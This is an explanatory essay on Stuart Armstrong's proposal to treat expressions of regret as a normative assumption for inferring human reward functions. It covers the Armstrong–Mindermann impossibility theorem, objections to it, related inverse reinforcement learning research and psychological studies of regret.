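# Stuart Armstrong's proposal to use regret to identify human rewards

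## Why behaviour alone does not show what a person wants

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores outcomes with numbers, and software learns by trial and error to collect a high score. For many tasks nobody knows how to write that function, and in 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the idea of recovering it from demonstrations. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) say the largest published use they know of is route planning. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Economists have a parallel method called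 dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust stress that both fields assume people choose rationally given their beliefs, apart from random shocks.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, asked how much of the method still works without that premise. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a person's behaviour is compatible with any set of wants, even if an observer knows all of it. In "Normative assumptions: regret", a post online by early November 2017, Armstrong proposed filling this gap with the premise that when people feel or express regret, they give true information about what they wanted.

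### Tea, coffee and the planner

If a woman always orders tea when she can choose between tea and coffee, at least three explanations predict the same orders. The most obvious is that she likes tea and is good at getting what she likes. She might also prefer coffee but always choose the drink she likes less, or she might want nothing at all and order tea by rote.

Armstrong and Mindermann turned this kind of case into a formal model. A policy, $\pi$, describes what a person does in every situation. A reward function, $R$, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, and represents what the person wants. A planner, $p$, is a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. A planner-reward pair $(p, R)$ is one account of a person, and it is compatible with the policy $\pi$ when $p(R) = \pi$.

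In the tea case, let $R_{\text{tea}}$ score tea at 1 and coffee at −1. An ordinary planner picks the drink with the highest score, so it chooses tea when given $R_{\text{tea}}$. An anti-rational planner picks the drink with the lowest score, so it also chooses tea when given $-R_{\text{tea}}$, the coffee lover's reward function. An indifferent planner chooses tea whatever the reward function, even if it is zero everywhere.

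In the model, the observer knows the woman's policy perfectly. The observer can already predict everything she will do, and everything she would do in cafés she never visits, so watching her further adds no information. Asking her what she likes does not help either, because her answers are part of her policy. An anti-rational planner that reproduces the whole policy reproduces the sentence "I like tea" as well as her orders.

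The theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. The proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann call trivial, takes $p$ to be the planner that returns $\pi$ for every input. They add a converse, that any planner capable of producing $\pi$ produces it from some reward function. Behaviour therefore puts no limit on the reward function and very little on the planner.

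Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward changes no choice, which is harmless because the order of preference stays the same. Other gaps close once the observer has seen an optimal agent act in enough different environments. The ambiguity between planner and reward is worse, since it can remain after any number of environments. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as an instance of David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without further premises, and they also put it in terms of probability. To say how likely a policy is under a given reward function, one has to add up over planners,

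$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p),$$

and the sum has no value until somebody supplies $P(p)$, the probability of each planner.

### What a wrong guess can cost

Suppose a machine has to serve this woman without knowing her reward function. Machine-learning researchers measure its possible loss with a quantity they call regret, here "technical regret": how much reward a policy loses compared with the best policy for the same reward function. Write $\mu$ for the machine's policy and $\mathrm{Reg}(\mu, R)$ for its technical regret. Armstrong and Mindermann took over a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2017 for machines that see their own reward through a corrupted signal:

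$$\max_{R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\mu, R)\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\mu',\,R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\mu', R).$$

Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function on which its technical regret, the gap between the reward it gets and the most it could have got, is at least half the maximum possible for any policy and reward function. The machine cannot rule that reward function out, because every reward function is compatible with the woman's behaviour. Suppose the machine has a single drink to serve. Giving tea to a coffee lover earns −1 when 1 was available, so the technical regret is 2, which is the maximum. Choosing the drink by tossing a coin gives an expected technical regret of 1, exactly half the maximum, whether she prefers tea or coffee, and no policy can guarantee less.

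Technical regret is very different from the human feeling of regret. It is the difference between two numbers, and computing it requires already having $R$. The woman's tea-drinking has zero technical regret on $R_{\text{tea}}$ and a large technical regret on $-R_{\text{tea}}$, and neither calculation depends on what she feels. Human regret is something she feels or voices, so an observer can notice it without knowing anything about $R$.

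One reviewer, in a report published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018), saw little novelty in this part of the paper. Everitt's group had already shown that any policy can perform badly without assumptions about how the reward is corrupted, and the planner plays the same role here as the corruption did there. The reviewer recommended emphasizing the paper's result about simplicity.

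### Why a simplicity prior does not help

Theorems of this type, which mathematicians call no-free-lunch theorems, usually lose their sting once simpler hypotheses get more probability. A rule that does this is a simplicity prior, a formal version of Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the object in question. They then built three degenerate pairs, compatible pairs that come straight from the policy and explain nothing:

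- $(p_\pi, 0)$ joins the indifferent planner to a reward function that is zero everywhere. The person wants nothing and follows $\pi$ by rote.
- $(p_g, R_\pi)$ joins a greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, to a reward function that gives 1 to whatever $\pi$ prescribes and 0 to everything else. The person wants, at each moment, to do exactly what she is doing.
- $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ flips both signs. The person always does what she hates most.

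$R_\pi$ is absurd when applied to the woman's whole life, even though it looks sensible for a single order of tea. She also scalds her tongue and leaves her umbrella on the bus, and under $R_\pi$ both are exactly what she wanted.

The proof that these pairs are simple starts from the fact that running $p$ on $R$ produces $\pi$ for any compatible pair, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. Each degenerate pair needs only a few symbols beyond that program, so all three are within a small constant $c$ of the length of the shortest compatible pair. The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as attaching a zero reward or flipping two signs are short. The result would fail in a language designed to give the believable account of a person the code "0".

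A second proof covers negated pairs. It defines the planner $-p$ by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. If $(p, R)$ is compatible with $\pi$, then so is $(-p, -R)$, because $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. The negated pair adds only two minus signs to the description. So for every believable account of a person, there is another of about the same length in which she wants the exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the believable pair is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. A proof would be hard to give because it would need a formal definition of "believable", which would come close to solving the original problem. Their main argument is that a believable pair has to describe the person's biases, specifying for every situation how far her choice falls short of what she wants. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what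 they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A believable pair has to get the size of every such effect right. In a degenerate pair, the shortfall is the same at every step and takes no space to describe.

They also argue that the policy $\pi$ does not determine what counts as a mistake. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people, after hearing an argument, changed their minds about which answer to a well-known choice puzzle was rational. Choosing one believable pair would therefore require information that the policy does not contain. Finally, they point out that people have theorised about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for inferring what people want from their behaviour.

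Occam's razor still fails if the measure of simplicity is changed. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves $(p_\pi, 0)$ as simple as before, and the other two degenerate pairs also remain simple if planners may read the source code of a reward function. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex fails too. For example, one can treat the woman as acting by rote before noon and as wanting whatever she does after noon. Splitting her behaviour this way can divide the complexity between planner and reward function in any proportion.

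### Kokotajlo's objection

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo questioned the conjecture, suggesting that the believable pair might be the simplest way to generate the policy. Everything that Armstrong and Mindermann proved is consistent with this. Each degenerate pair contains a program for $\pi$, and if the shortest such program is "run the believable planner on the believable reward function", then the degenerate pairs are the believable pair plus some extra code, and so slightly longer. The arguments for the conjecture do not rule this out. The believable pair may be enormous, but other ways of generating the same behaviour may be longer still, because human behaviour comes from a large, messy brain.

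Kokotajlo added that the argument would prove too much, because it would also apply to physics. Physics can be described as a search for laws $L$ and initial conditions $C$ that generate the history of the universe, $E$, so that $L(C) = E$. This search also has degenerate solutions, such as empty initial conditions with the law "$E$ happens", or initial conditions equal to $E$ with a law that does nothing. If degenerate pairs defeat Occam's razor for wants, they should also defeat it for the laws of nature, and few philosophers of science would accept that. Kokotajlo suspected that the razor is not enough to identify human preferences, but he thought this argument failed to show it.

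Armstrong agreed that the proofs about degenerate pairs have much stronger formal support than the claim about the believable pair. He defended that claim by comparing compressed files. If one file unpacks into a picture, and a second file unpacks into the same picture plus another that is complicated and partly independent, the second file has to be larger. The believable pair yields the policy and also a detailed map of the person's biases, so it should be longer than the policy alone. Kokotajlo answered that this argument assumes its conclusion, since on his hypothesis the map is already implicit in the shortest program for the policy. Armstrong allowed that a simple derivation might exist, but took the failure to find one as evidence against it.

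Two bits of information are enough to rule out the known degenerate pairs, so these did not worry Armstrong much. But other pairs that are almost as degenerate would satisfy the new restriction, and excluding those takes more information, until someone has in effect specified the believable pair by hand. Another commenter argued that, with a great many decompositions of similar length, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the right one were the shortest. Kokotajlo replied that similar length is not equal length, and that any good theory in any field has countless slightly longer variants.

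That reply has some force. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a pair ten bits longer than its rival gets about a thousandth of the rival's weight. The proofs determine the complexity of the degenerate and negated pairs only to within the constant $c$, and even a modest $c$ could make the believable pair much more or much less probable than these. The proofs show that the razor is not guaranteed to select the believable pair. Whether it would select a degenerate one depends on the unproved conjecture.

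Two accounts of a person can predict the same behaviour but involve different reward functions, and a machine that maximises one may do the opposite of a machine that maximises the other. Armstrong contrasted this with physics in a later post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. He imagined a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. No observation could separate this theory from Einstein's, and both work equally well for prediction. A commenter on the post gave two explanations that can both fit everything a man does. He may drink coffee because of some weakness and would rather not, so helping him means less coffee. He may avoid heroin only by mistake, since he would behave like someone who wants it once he had tried it, so helping him means supplying heroin.

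Kokotajlo replied that physicists also want more than prediction. They want to know, for example, what would have happened if somebody had posted the nuclear launch codes online, and the law "$E$ happens" implies only that nothing would have changed, which is useless. But $E$ is a single history, whereas a policy also covers situations that never arise. Two compatible pairs therefore correspond to two physical theories that agree about every possible experiment, and choosing between such theories makes no practical difference to a physicist.

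### A prior that favours good planners

A commenter on Armstrong's posts about reward learning suggested supplying the missing $P(p)$ directly. The commenter would draw reward functions at random, with simpler ones more likely, and score each planner by the average reward it earns across the draws. A planner's probability would then increase with its score, for instance in proportion to the exponential of the score. The commenter called this an evolutionary prior, reasoning that planners that usually achieve their goals are more likely to exist.

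If $R_{\text{tea}}$ and $-R_{\text{tea}}$ are equally likely, the ordinary planner scores 1, the indifferent planner 0 and the anti-rational planner −1. Exponential weighting then makes the ordinary planner about seven times as probable as the anti-rational one, so this prior can separate a pair from its negation, which simplicity alone could not do. It does much less to rule out $R_\pi$. A flawless planner has the highest score, and when paired with $R_\pi$ it reproduces every blunder the woman makes and treats it as intended. Only the length of $R_\pi$ counts against that pair, and no behaviour can determine how heavily to weigh length against planning skill.

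The prior is itself a normative assumption, which means that it favours some compatible pairs over others and cannot be learned from observing behaviour. It assumes that people are mostly competent at getting what they want. Evolution gives this assumption some outside support, but it selects for reproduction, and Armstrong and Mindermann reject the idea that human goals roughly match what evolution selects for.

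### How much the observer has to know about the planner

The theorem is too simple for later work to overturn, and recent research has mostly measured how much an observer must know about the planner before behaviour becomes informative. Some ambiguity about the reward function remains even when the observer knows the planner fully. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers a known, noisily optimal planner, for which behaviour determines the reward function only up to a "potential", a bonus attached to situations that cancels out over time. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that this ambiguity is harmless if the learned reward function is used in the environment where the machine learned it, but is not guaranteed to be harmless elsewhere.

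A slightly wrong planner is a bigger problem. Skalse and Abate examined the three standard models of behaviour, perfect optimality and two forms of noisy optimality. The noisy models are robust to a wrong guess about the amount of noise. But under all three models, a slight error about how steeply the person discounts the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward function. All three assume a constant discount rate, and a large behavioural literature finds that people do not discount at a constant rate. The mistake will not show up as a poor fit either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that one of the noisy models can explain any policy that gives every action some chance, so the method always returns a reward function, which need not be the person's own.

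The positive results all use information from outside the behaviour. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, narrow down the reward function from several imperfect demonstrators, none of whom has to be close to optimal. Their method needs a stated upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short, which is an assumption about the planner. Even then, they need a further condition to rule out a reward function that is equal everywhere, the formal version of wanting nothing. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network on behaviour paired with known rewards, and it works even with very bad demonstrations in simulated robot tasks. This method requires that somebody already knows the rewards in the training set, and that the people observed later behave in the same way as those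 in the training set.

Experiments on the person can help too, within limits. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. If a fixed bias distorts how the user perceives those payoffs, the user acts exactly like an unbiased user in a different environment, and no method based only on actions can tell the two apart better than a random guess. Confirmation bias, which grows with the user's confidence, is easier to detect. The observer makes the favoured option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives it up, while a biased one explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. The same test can fail for a fixed bias. These findings are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the policy they consider already includes the person's response to every such experiment. The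 test works because Biechy and colleagues specify in advance how both kinds of user learn and choose, so they have only two planners to tell apart.

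## Regret as part of the definition of reward

Armstrong's *Normative assumptions: regret*, posted on 31 October 2017, starts from a puzzle. People routinely judge one another's wants and mistakes without being given a list of planners to choose from, and they often agree. This is odd if behaviour cannot show what a person wants. For example, almost everyone who hears about anchoring, where an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay, calls it a bias rather than a preference for paying prices close to a number one has just heard.

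The behaviour alone does not show that the shopper made a mistake. A commenter on Armstrong's follow-up of 3 November 2017, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, pointed out that somebody might enjoy being anchored and might pay extra for it, as people pay for other pleasures. The commenter thought that people call anchoring a bias because it is not the sort of thing they care about, and that no record of behaviour contains this fact.

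Armstrong adds that people's judgements about each other often predict well. This is less puzzling than their agreement, because a pair and its negation make the same predictions, so predictive success cannot explain why people prefer the same one. Armstrong and Mindermann reason that their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people who agree must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. The claim that people need such assumptions to rule out the degenerate pairs depends partly on the conjecture that Kokotajlo questioned.

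### What a normative assumption is

A normative assumption favours one compatible pair, $(p, R)$, over another, $(p', R')$, and it can take two forms. Suppose an observer hears the woman from the café say "I like tea" and calls this observation $o$. Both pairs give $o$ the same probability, so hearing it leaves their relative odds where they were. A normative assumption multiplies the odds by some further factor $k$:

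$$\frac{P(p,R \mid o)}{P(p',R' \mid o)} = k \cdot \frac{P(p,R)}{P(p',R')}.$$

Let $(p, R)$ be the competent tea lover and $(p', R')$ the anti-rational coffee lover, with even odds at the start. If the observer assumes that statements of liking are usually true and sets $k = 9$, the probability of the tea lover rises from 50 to 90 per cent. Here the assumption is an extra update after the ordinary one. The observer could instead include the factor of nine in the prior, before hearing any statement, and reach the same 90 per cent.

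Armstrong treats the two forms as equivalent, though one may be practical to compute when the other is not. To put $k$ into the prior, the observer must work out in advance what the woman would say in every situation under every candidate pair. With the extra update, the observer can wait until she speaks.

The philosopher David Lewis encountered a similar need in 1974, when he asked how the physical facts about a person could determine what the person believes and desires. According to Elliott (2021), Lewis held from the beginning that an adequate answer would require substantive constraints on the contents of those beliefs and desires.

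### Estimating a reward or defining one

Armstrong also makes the stronger claim that normative assumptions are "part of the definition of the human reward function", because observation cannot supply them. On this view, a procedure that uses regret helps to define what "this person's reward function" means, rather than discovering a reward function that already existed.

In *Learning values, or defining them?*, Armstrong explains the difference between learning and defining with two questions. The first is whether a teapot is orbiting between Earth and Mars, which has an answer even though nobody has searched for it. The second is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which Maradona scored with his hand and the referee allowed the goal. Everybody already has the relevant facts about the match, and whether Argentina properly won depends on whether winning means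 getting the official result or getting it within the rules. Armstrong thinks questions about a person's true reward are usually like the football question. Someone who believes in a hidden true reward will respond to a procedure's odd results by trying to make it converge better on a target that nobody has defined. Armstrong would rather ask whether the procedure is an acceptable definition.

In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Armstrong describes a survey that provides some evidence for this view. Respondents were asked whether American journalists should be able to report freely from the USSR, and 90 per cent agreed when this question came first, but only 66 per cent agreed when a question about communist journalists came before it. Some people's answers therefore depended on the order of the questions, and Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask what those people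 "really" valued.

The survey suggests that some wants are indefinite, but neither it nor the theorem shows that all of them are. A question that observation cannot settle is not necessarily a question of definition. Armstrong grants that the teapot might fall into the Sun before anyone could look for it, and there would still have been a fact about where it was. In the same way, the woman may have a definite liking for tea that her behaviour cannot prove.

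A commenter on the regret post objected that Armstrong's account of where normative assumptions come from seems to presuppose moral anti-realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* defines this traditionally as the denial that moral facts exist independently of minds. The commenter added that a realist could explain the same proposal just as well.

The formal proposal does not depend on this premise, because the factor $k$ works the same way whether it represents confidence in a hidden fact or a decision about how to use the word "want". Moral realism is also a slightly different issue. What one woman wants from a café is a fact about her mind, if it is a fact at all, and a moral realist could still think her wants are indefinite. Armstrong says the advice to focus on the procedure holds even if moral realists are right, because nobody has a satisfactory definition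 of the true reward.

The choice of view affects how the regret assumption can fail. Armstrong holds that normative assumptions are neither correct nor incorrect in themselves, and that people can only judge whether they give a good definition. If instead there is a hidden fact about what the woman wants, the assumption can be false, in which case a machine that relies on it will pursue the wrong reward function.

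In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2018) accepts that machines need normative assumptions to learn human values and asks which view of moral facts is safest to build into them. Worley imagines a machine that wrongly takes the Golden Rule to be a moral fact. Alice wants to be the only one who eats cake, and Bob wants to be the only one who eats pie. Their wishes are compatible, but because Alice would deny cake to others, the machine infers that she must not really want any herself. It makes the same inference about Bob and pie. Worley recommends building the machine to stay undecided about moral facts so that it can adopt norms provisionally and revise them. The regret assumption could be one of those provisional norms.

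### What regret adds

Armstrong proposes using regret because it seems to be one of the main ways people work out what they want and what mistakes they have made. He assumes that "feelings and expressions of regret encode true reward information".

Suppose a contestant in a spelling bee misspells a word, is eliminated and is plainly upset. Under $R_\pi$, the degenerate reward function that rewards whatever a person does, she wanted to misspell the word. The regret assumption rules this out. It treats her distress as true information that she wanted to spell the word correctly, so the misspelling must have come from her planner.

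Her tears and her "I knew that one!" are behaviour, so every compatible pair already predicts them. The assumption therefore adds no new data about what she does. It is a rule for interpreting expressions of regret, and it gives them more weight than her spelling as evidence of her reward. A policy does not include feelings she never shows, so an observer would need some other way to detect them. Armstrong's post groups feelings with expressions of them and leaves the distinction for later.

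In *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, Armstrong distinguishes regret about an outcome from regret about one's own decision, as when someone says "Why didn't I stop to think?" An observer learns mostly about the reward function from the first kind. The second also helps people see themselves as partly irrational, which is information about the planner.

Armstrong's worked example involves a gift that arrives by chance, so the person has no decision to regret. Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as regret at all. *An encompassing account of regret* (2025) defends the view that it does, defining regret as discomfort at how things are or will be when they seem worse than some other possibility in light of something one values. A reply to Hurka in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service takes the narrower view that, strictly speaking, people can regret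 only what relates to their own choices, though they can deplore or resent other misfortunes. If that is right, the example is about disappointment. The mathematics would be the same, but the assumption about regret would have to cover disappointment as well.

### The sword and the iPhone

A man has a 50 per cent chance of receiving a sword ($s$) and a 50 per cent chance of receiving an iPhone ($i$). He then says either "I'm happy with my gift" ($h$) or "I'm unhappy with my gift" ($\neg h$). Armstrong gives him a reward function with four weights, any of which can be negative:

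$$R(\alpha,\beta,\gamma,\delta) = \alpha R(s-i) + \beta R(h-\neg h) + \gamma R(h-\neg h \mid s) + \delta R(h-\neg h \mid i).$$

- $\alpha$ is how much more reward he gets from the sword than from the iPhone.
- $\beta$ is how much more he gets from saying he is happy than from saying he is unhappy, whichever gift he has.
- $\gamma$ is an addition to $\beta$ that applies only if he has the sword.
- $\delta$ is an addition to $\beta$ that applies only if he has the iPhone.

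The last three weights represent whether he likes or dislikes making the remarks, regardless of what they mean. A man can therefore prefer the sword and also enjoy saying he is unhappy with it.

His policy is to say $h$ after the sword and $\neg h$ after the iPhone. Armstrong admits only two planners, the fully rational $p$ and the fully anti-rational $-p$. With the sword in hand, saying $h$ earns the man $\beta + \gamma$ more than saying $\neg h$. A rational man says $h$ only if this is at least zero, so $\gamma \ge -\beta$. With the iPhone, saying $h$ earns him $\beta + \delta$ more, and a rational man says $\neg h$ only if this is at most zero, so $-\beta \ge \delta$. Together,

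$$\gamma \ge -\beta \ge \delta \quad\text{for } p, \qquad\qquad \gamma \le -\beta \le \delta \quad\text{for } -p.$$

The second condition reverses the first because an anti-rational man makes whichever remark gives him less reward. A reader of the post could not reproduce the first condition, since the $R$ terms might differ in size. The reply was that each $R$ term is scaled to 1 or 0, so any difference in size comes from the weights.

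Neither condition depends on $\alpha$. The man does not choose his gift and already has it when he speaks, so what he says does not change the reward he gets from it. Even an observer who knew he was rational could not tell which gift he prefers. The table gives four pairs that all produce his policy.

| Planner | $(\alpha, \beta, \gamma, \delta)$ | The man on this account | With the regret assumption |
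|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | (2, 0, 1, −1) | Prefers the sword, wants to be honest and succeeds | Survives |
| $p$ | (−2, 0, 1, −1) | Prefers the iPhone, wants to lie and succeeds | Excluded |
| $-p$ | (−2, 0, −1, 1) | Prefers the iPhone, wants to be honest and fails | Excluded |
| $-p$ | (2, 0, −1, 1) | Prefers the sword, wants to lie and fails | Survives |

(Some of these rewards fall outside the range from −1 to 1 used earlier. Dividing every weight by three would bring them back inside it without changing any choice.)

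Under the regret assumption, his complaint about the iPhone is true. Since he would not have complained about the sword, it follows that he does not prefer the iPhone. This adds the condition $\alpha \ge 0$ for both planners and excludes the third pair in the table, which is the negation of the first. Simplicity could not reliably separate those two pairs, because negating a pair barely changes its length.

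The assumption also allows the fourth pair, which Armstrong finds interesting. In this pair, the man wants the sword and wants to mislead people about it, but he is so bad at lying that he always tells the truth. The man prefers the sword in both remaining pairs, so a machine that only chooses his next present doesn't need to distinguish between them. The difference does matter for a machine that helps him write thank-you letters, because he wants to write an honest letter in one pair and a dishonest letter in the other.

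### When the man can seek the sword

Armstrong next lets the man influence which gift he gets. Suppose he can either raise the chance of a sword to 80 per cent or lower it to 20 per cent. With $\alpha = 2$, the gift is worth 1.6 to him on average in the first case and 0.4 in the second. A rational man raises the chance and an anti-rational man lowers it. Armstrong concludes that the man is rational if he pursues the sword and then says he is happy with it, and anti-rational if he avoids the sword but still says he wanted it.

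That inference works for the weights in the table, but not for all weights. Consider an anti-rational man with weights (0.5, 0, −1, 1), who slightly prefers the sword and strongly wants to lie about it. If he gets the sword, he gains 0.5 from it and loses 1 by telling the truth, for a total of −0.5. If he gets the iPhone, he says he is unhappy and his total is 0. An anti-rational planner that looks ahead to both steps chooses the lower total, so he seeks the sword, praises it and appears rational. To exclude him, an observer has to assume that the gift matters more to him than what he says about it, or that his planner handles each decision separately.

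With two decisions, a planner can also be mixed, meaning rational in one task and anti-rational in the other. If the planner handles the decisions separately, two kinds of account fit a man who seeks the sword and praises it. He may be rational in both tasks and honest, or he may be rational when he pursues gifts and anti-rational when he speaks, which again makes him a failed liar.

The simplicity prior gives the mixed planner less weight, because "choose the best option" is a shorter rule than "choose the best option when acting and the worst when speaking". The prior can do this only because the regret assumption has already removed the negated pair.

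Armstrong suggests repeating the experiment with variations. One trial with a sword does not show how the man would choose between a bicycle and a guitar, and he might be rational about swords but anti-rational about bicycles. Each time he pursues the thing he says he wants, the observer can discard the planners that would have gone wrong in that trial. Planners that go wrong only in untried cases take longer to describe, because the description must specify where the switch happens. Repetition does much less to rule out the possibility that the man is anti-rational only in speech, because the same short clause describes that behavior in every trial. Armstrong concludes that a man whose actions consistently match his stated wants is most likely rational, provided that his expressions of regret are always true, which in real life depends on the context.

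### The indifferent planner survives

Armstrong's example leaves out the indifferent planner, $p_\pi$, which returns the same policy whatever reward function it receives. Suppose $\pi$ now includes the man's efforts to get the sword as well as his remarks, and $p_\pi$ is paired with the weights (2, 0, 0, 0). This pair describes a man who prefers the sword, does not care what he says, and would act the same way whatever he preferred.

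The pair is compatible with his behaviour, and it satisfies the regret assumption because $\alpha = 2$. Letting him seek the sword does not exclude the pair, since seeking the sword is part of the routine. Simplicity does not reliably exclude it either, because the degenerate pair $(p_\pi, 0)$ is already among the shortest, and changing the zero to "2 for the sword" takes only a few more symbols. Repeating the experiment with other gifts does not help much, because a short rule can build the matching reward function from the policy by giving reward for whichever gift he does not complain about.

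In an example this small, the rational pair might still be a few symbols shorter. Kokotajlo's question about which description is shortest applies again for a whole human life.

The example avoids $p_\pi$ only because Armstrong allows just $p$ and $-p$ at first and later adds mixtures of the two. That restriction is a second normative assumption. It rules out the possibility that the man acts by rote, which the regret assumption does not.

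This makes no difference to choosing his next present, since the man who acts by rote also prefers the sword. It matters for everything he never expresses regret about. Suppose he cycles to work every day and never mentions it. If he is rational, his cycling is evidence that he likes cycling or something it brings him, but if his planner is $p_\pi$, it is no evidence of this, because he would cycle no matter what he wanted. An observer could assume that a planner must respond to its reward function, for instance by requiring $p(R) \ne p(-R)$. No observation could confirm this, since it concerns what the man would do if he had different wants. The assumption would exclude $p_\pi$, but it would still allow a planner that responds only to his wish for a sword.

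## When regret misreports what a person wanted

Armstrong asked whether the regret assumption gives a good definition of what a person wants, and answered "kinda". People do not always mean the regret they express, and sincere regret can misrepresent what they wanted at the time. The same assumption also has to cover regrets ranging from a badly chosen present to a wasted career.

### Thanking a formal relative

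Armstrong's example of insincerity in *Normative assumptions: regret* is a person speaking to "a beloved but formal relative" who has just given them a present. The man with the sword or the iPhone would tell such a relative that he was happy with either. The regret assumption would then imply that he does not care which one he gets.

The obvious fix is to ignore what people say about a present in front of the giver. Armstrong thinks the simplicity prior stops working once exceptions like this are allowed. In the sword example, simplicity could favour the rational planner only because the regret assumption had already settled which gift the man preferred. If the truth of a remark depends on who is listening, an observer can keep almost any reward function by attributing conflicting remarks to politeness. The correct list of exceptions is probably long, since they depend on the speaker's relationship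 with the listener and even on whether he is talking about that gift at all. A simplicity prior penalises long lists, so somebody would have to write this one by hand.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) are more hopeful in a footnote to *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*. They argue that simplicity does help once the observer accepts that shame and regret carry information about reward, because it is simpler to assume that all or most episodes of shame mean similar things. The two arguments are compatible, because simplicity favours a uniform rule over separate rules for different cases, and the uniform rule is right about the spelling bee but wrong about the formal relative.

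Armstrong allows that the weaker assumption, that stated regret is often correct, still helps identify what a person wants. How much it helps depends on whether the errors are independent. If each remark multiplies the odds by nine, two independent remarks multiply them by 81, and ten by more than three billion. But a man who praises ten presents from ten relatives may be telling the same polite lie each time, in which case a machine that treated his remarks as independent would assign near certainty to something false.

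### Asking people whether they meant it

One of Armstrong's repairs is to ask people whether the regret they expressed in one situation was genuine, and whether it would be genuine in another. If the observer assumes that the answers are true, the answers supply the missing exceptions. Assuming they are true is a further normative assumption, and it also relies on what people say.

Armstrong described the difficulty three days later in *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*. A database of statements that people have labelled as lies or truths is only more human testimony. If a man's claim "I am not racist" is unreliable, so is his assurance that he was telling the truth. Getting other people to label his statements means using their biases to judge his. Armstrong accepts that a machine learns only from human answers of some sort, but adds that human feedback separates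 some categories better than others.

The regress is less harmful when the reason for lying disappears at the next level. Many people who would never tell a relative they dislike a present would admit to a researcher that they lie about presents. But the man who denies being racist has the same motive to mislead in both of his statements.

People can also be honest but wrong about how their own regret works. Psychologists have compared the regret people expect with the regret they feel. Neither they nor the philosophers discussed below were writing about Armstrong's proposal, but their work bears on it. In *Looking forward to looking backward* (2004), Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues found that subway riders overestimated how much more regret they would feel after nearly catching a train than after clearly missing it. Students made the same mistake about nearly winning a contest. The researchers'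 explanation was that people are better at avoiding self-blame than they realise.

Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, suspected that a consolation prize had softened the students' regret, so they ran a similar contest without one. Participants ranked seven household products by price in two different ways and chose the ranking they thought was correct. Some then learned that the ranking they had rejected was the right one, while others only imagined learning this. Those who experienced the near miss marked their regret at an average of 146 on a 225-millimetre line, compared with 104 for those who imagined it. Another group, who took part as real contestants but forecast their feelings, predicted 87.

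This time people underestimated their regret. The result depends somewhat on which participants are included, because Fernandez-Duque and Landers excluded 12 people who experienced the near miss but doubted the set-up. Including them would lower that group's average to about 125. *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* also found errors in both directions, with people overpredicting regret after a failed negotiation and slightly underpredicting it about course marks. A machine therefore cannot correct people's forecasts by shifting them all in the same direction. If the consolation prize explains the difference, a small change in circumstances changed the losers' regret even though they had wanted to win just as much.

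### Signs in the body and brain

Armstrong's other fix is to look for signs of genuine regret in the body and brain. In *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret* (2004), Camille, Coricelli and colleagues asked people to choose between two wheels of fortune on a screen. Each wheel could win or lose 50 or 200 French francs. Participants saw only their chosen wheel's result in some rounds and both results in others. They rated their feelings after each round from −50 to 50, and the researchers measured skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal.

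The 18 healthy participants felt bad about losing 50 francs if the other wheel would have won them 200, but roughly neutral about the same loss if the other wheel would have lost them 200. Even winning 50 made them unhappy when the other wheel would have won them 200. Their skin conductance was also higher when they could see that the wheel they had rejected had done better. Regret therefore has a bodily sign, at least on average. But the difference was modest (p = 0.04), and fear or embarrassment can also raise skin conductance, so it could not show whether a particular remark was sincere.

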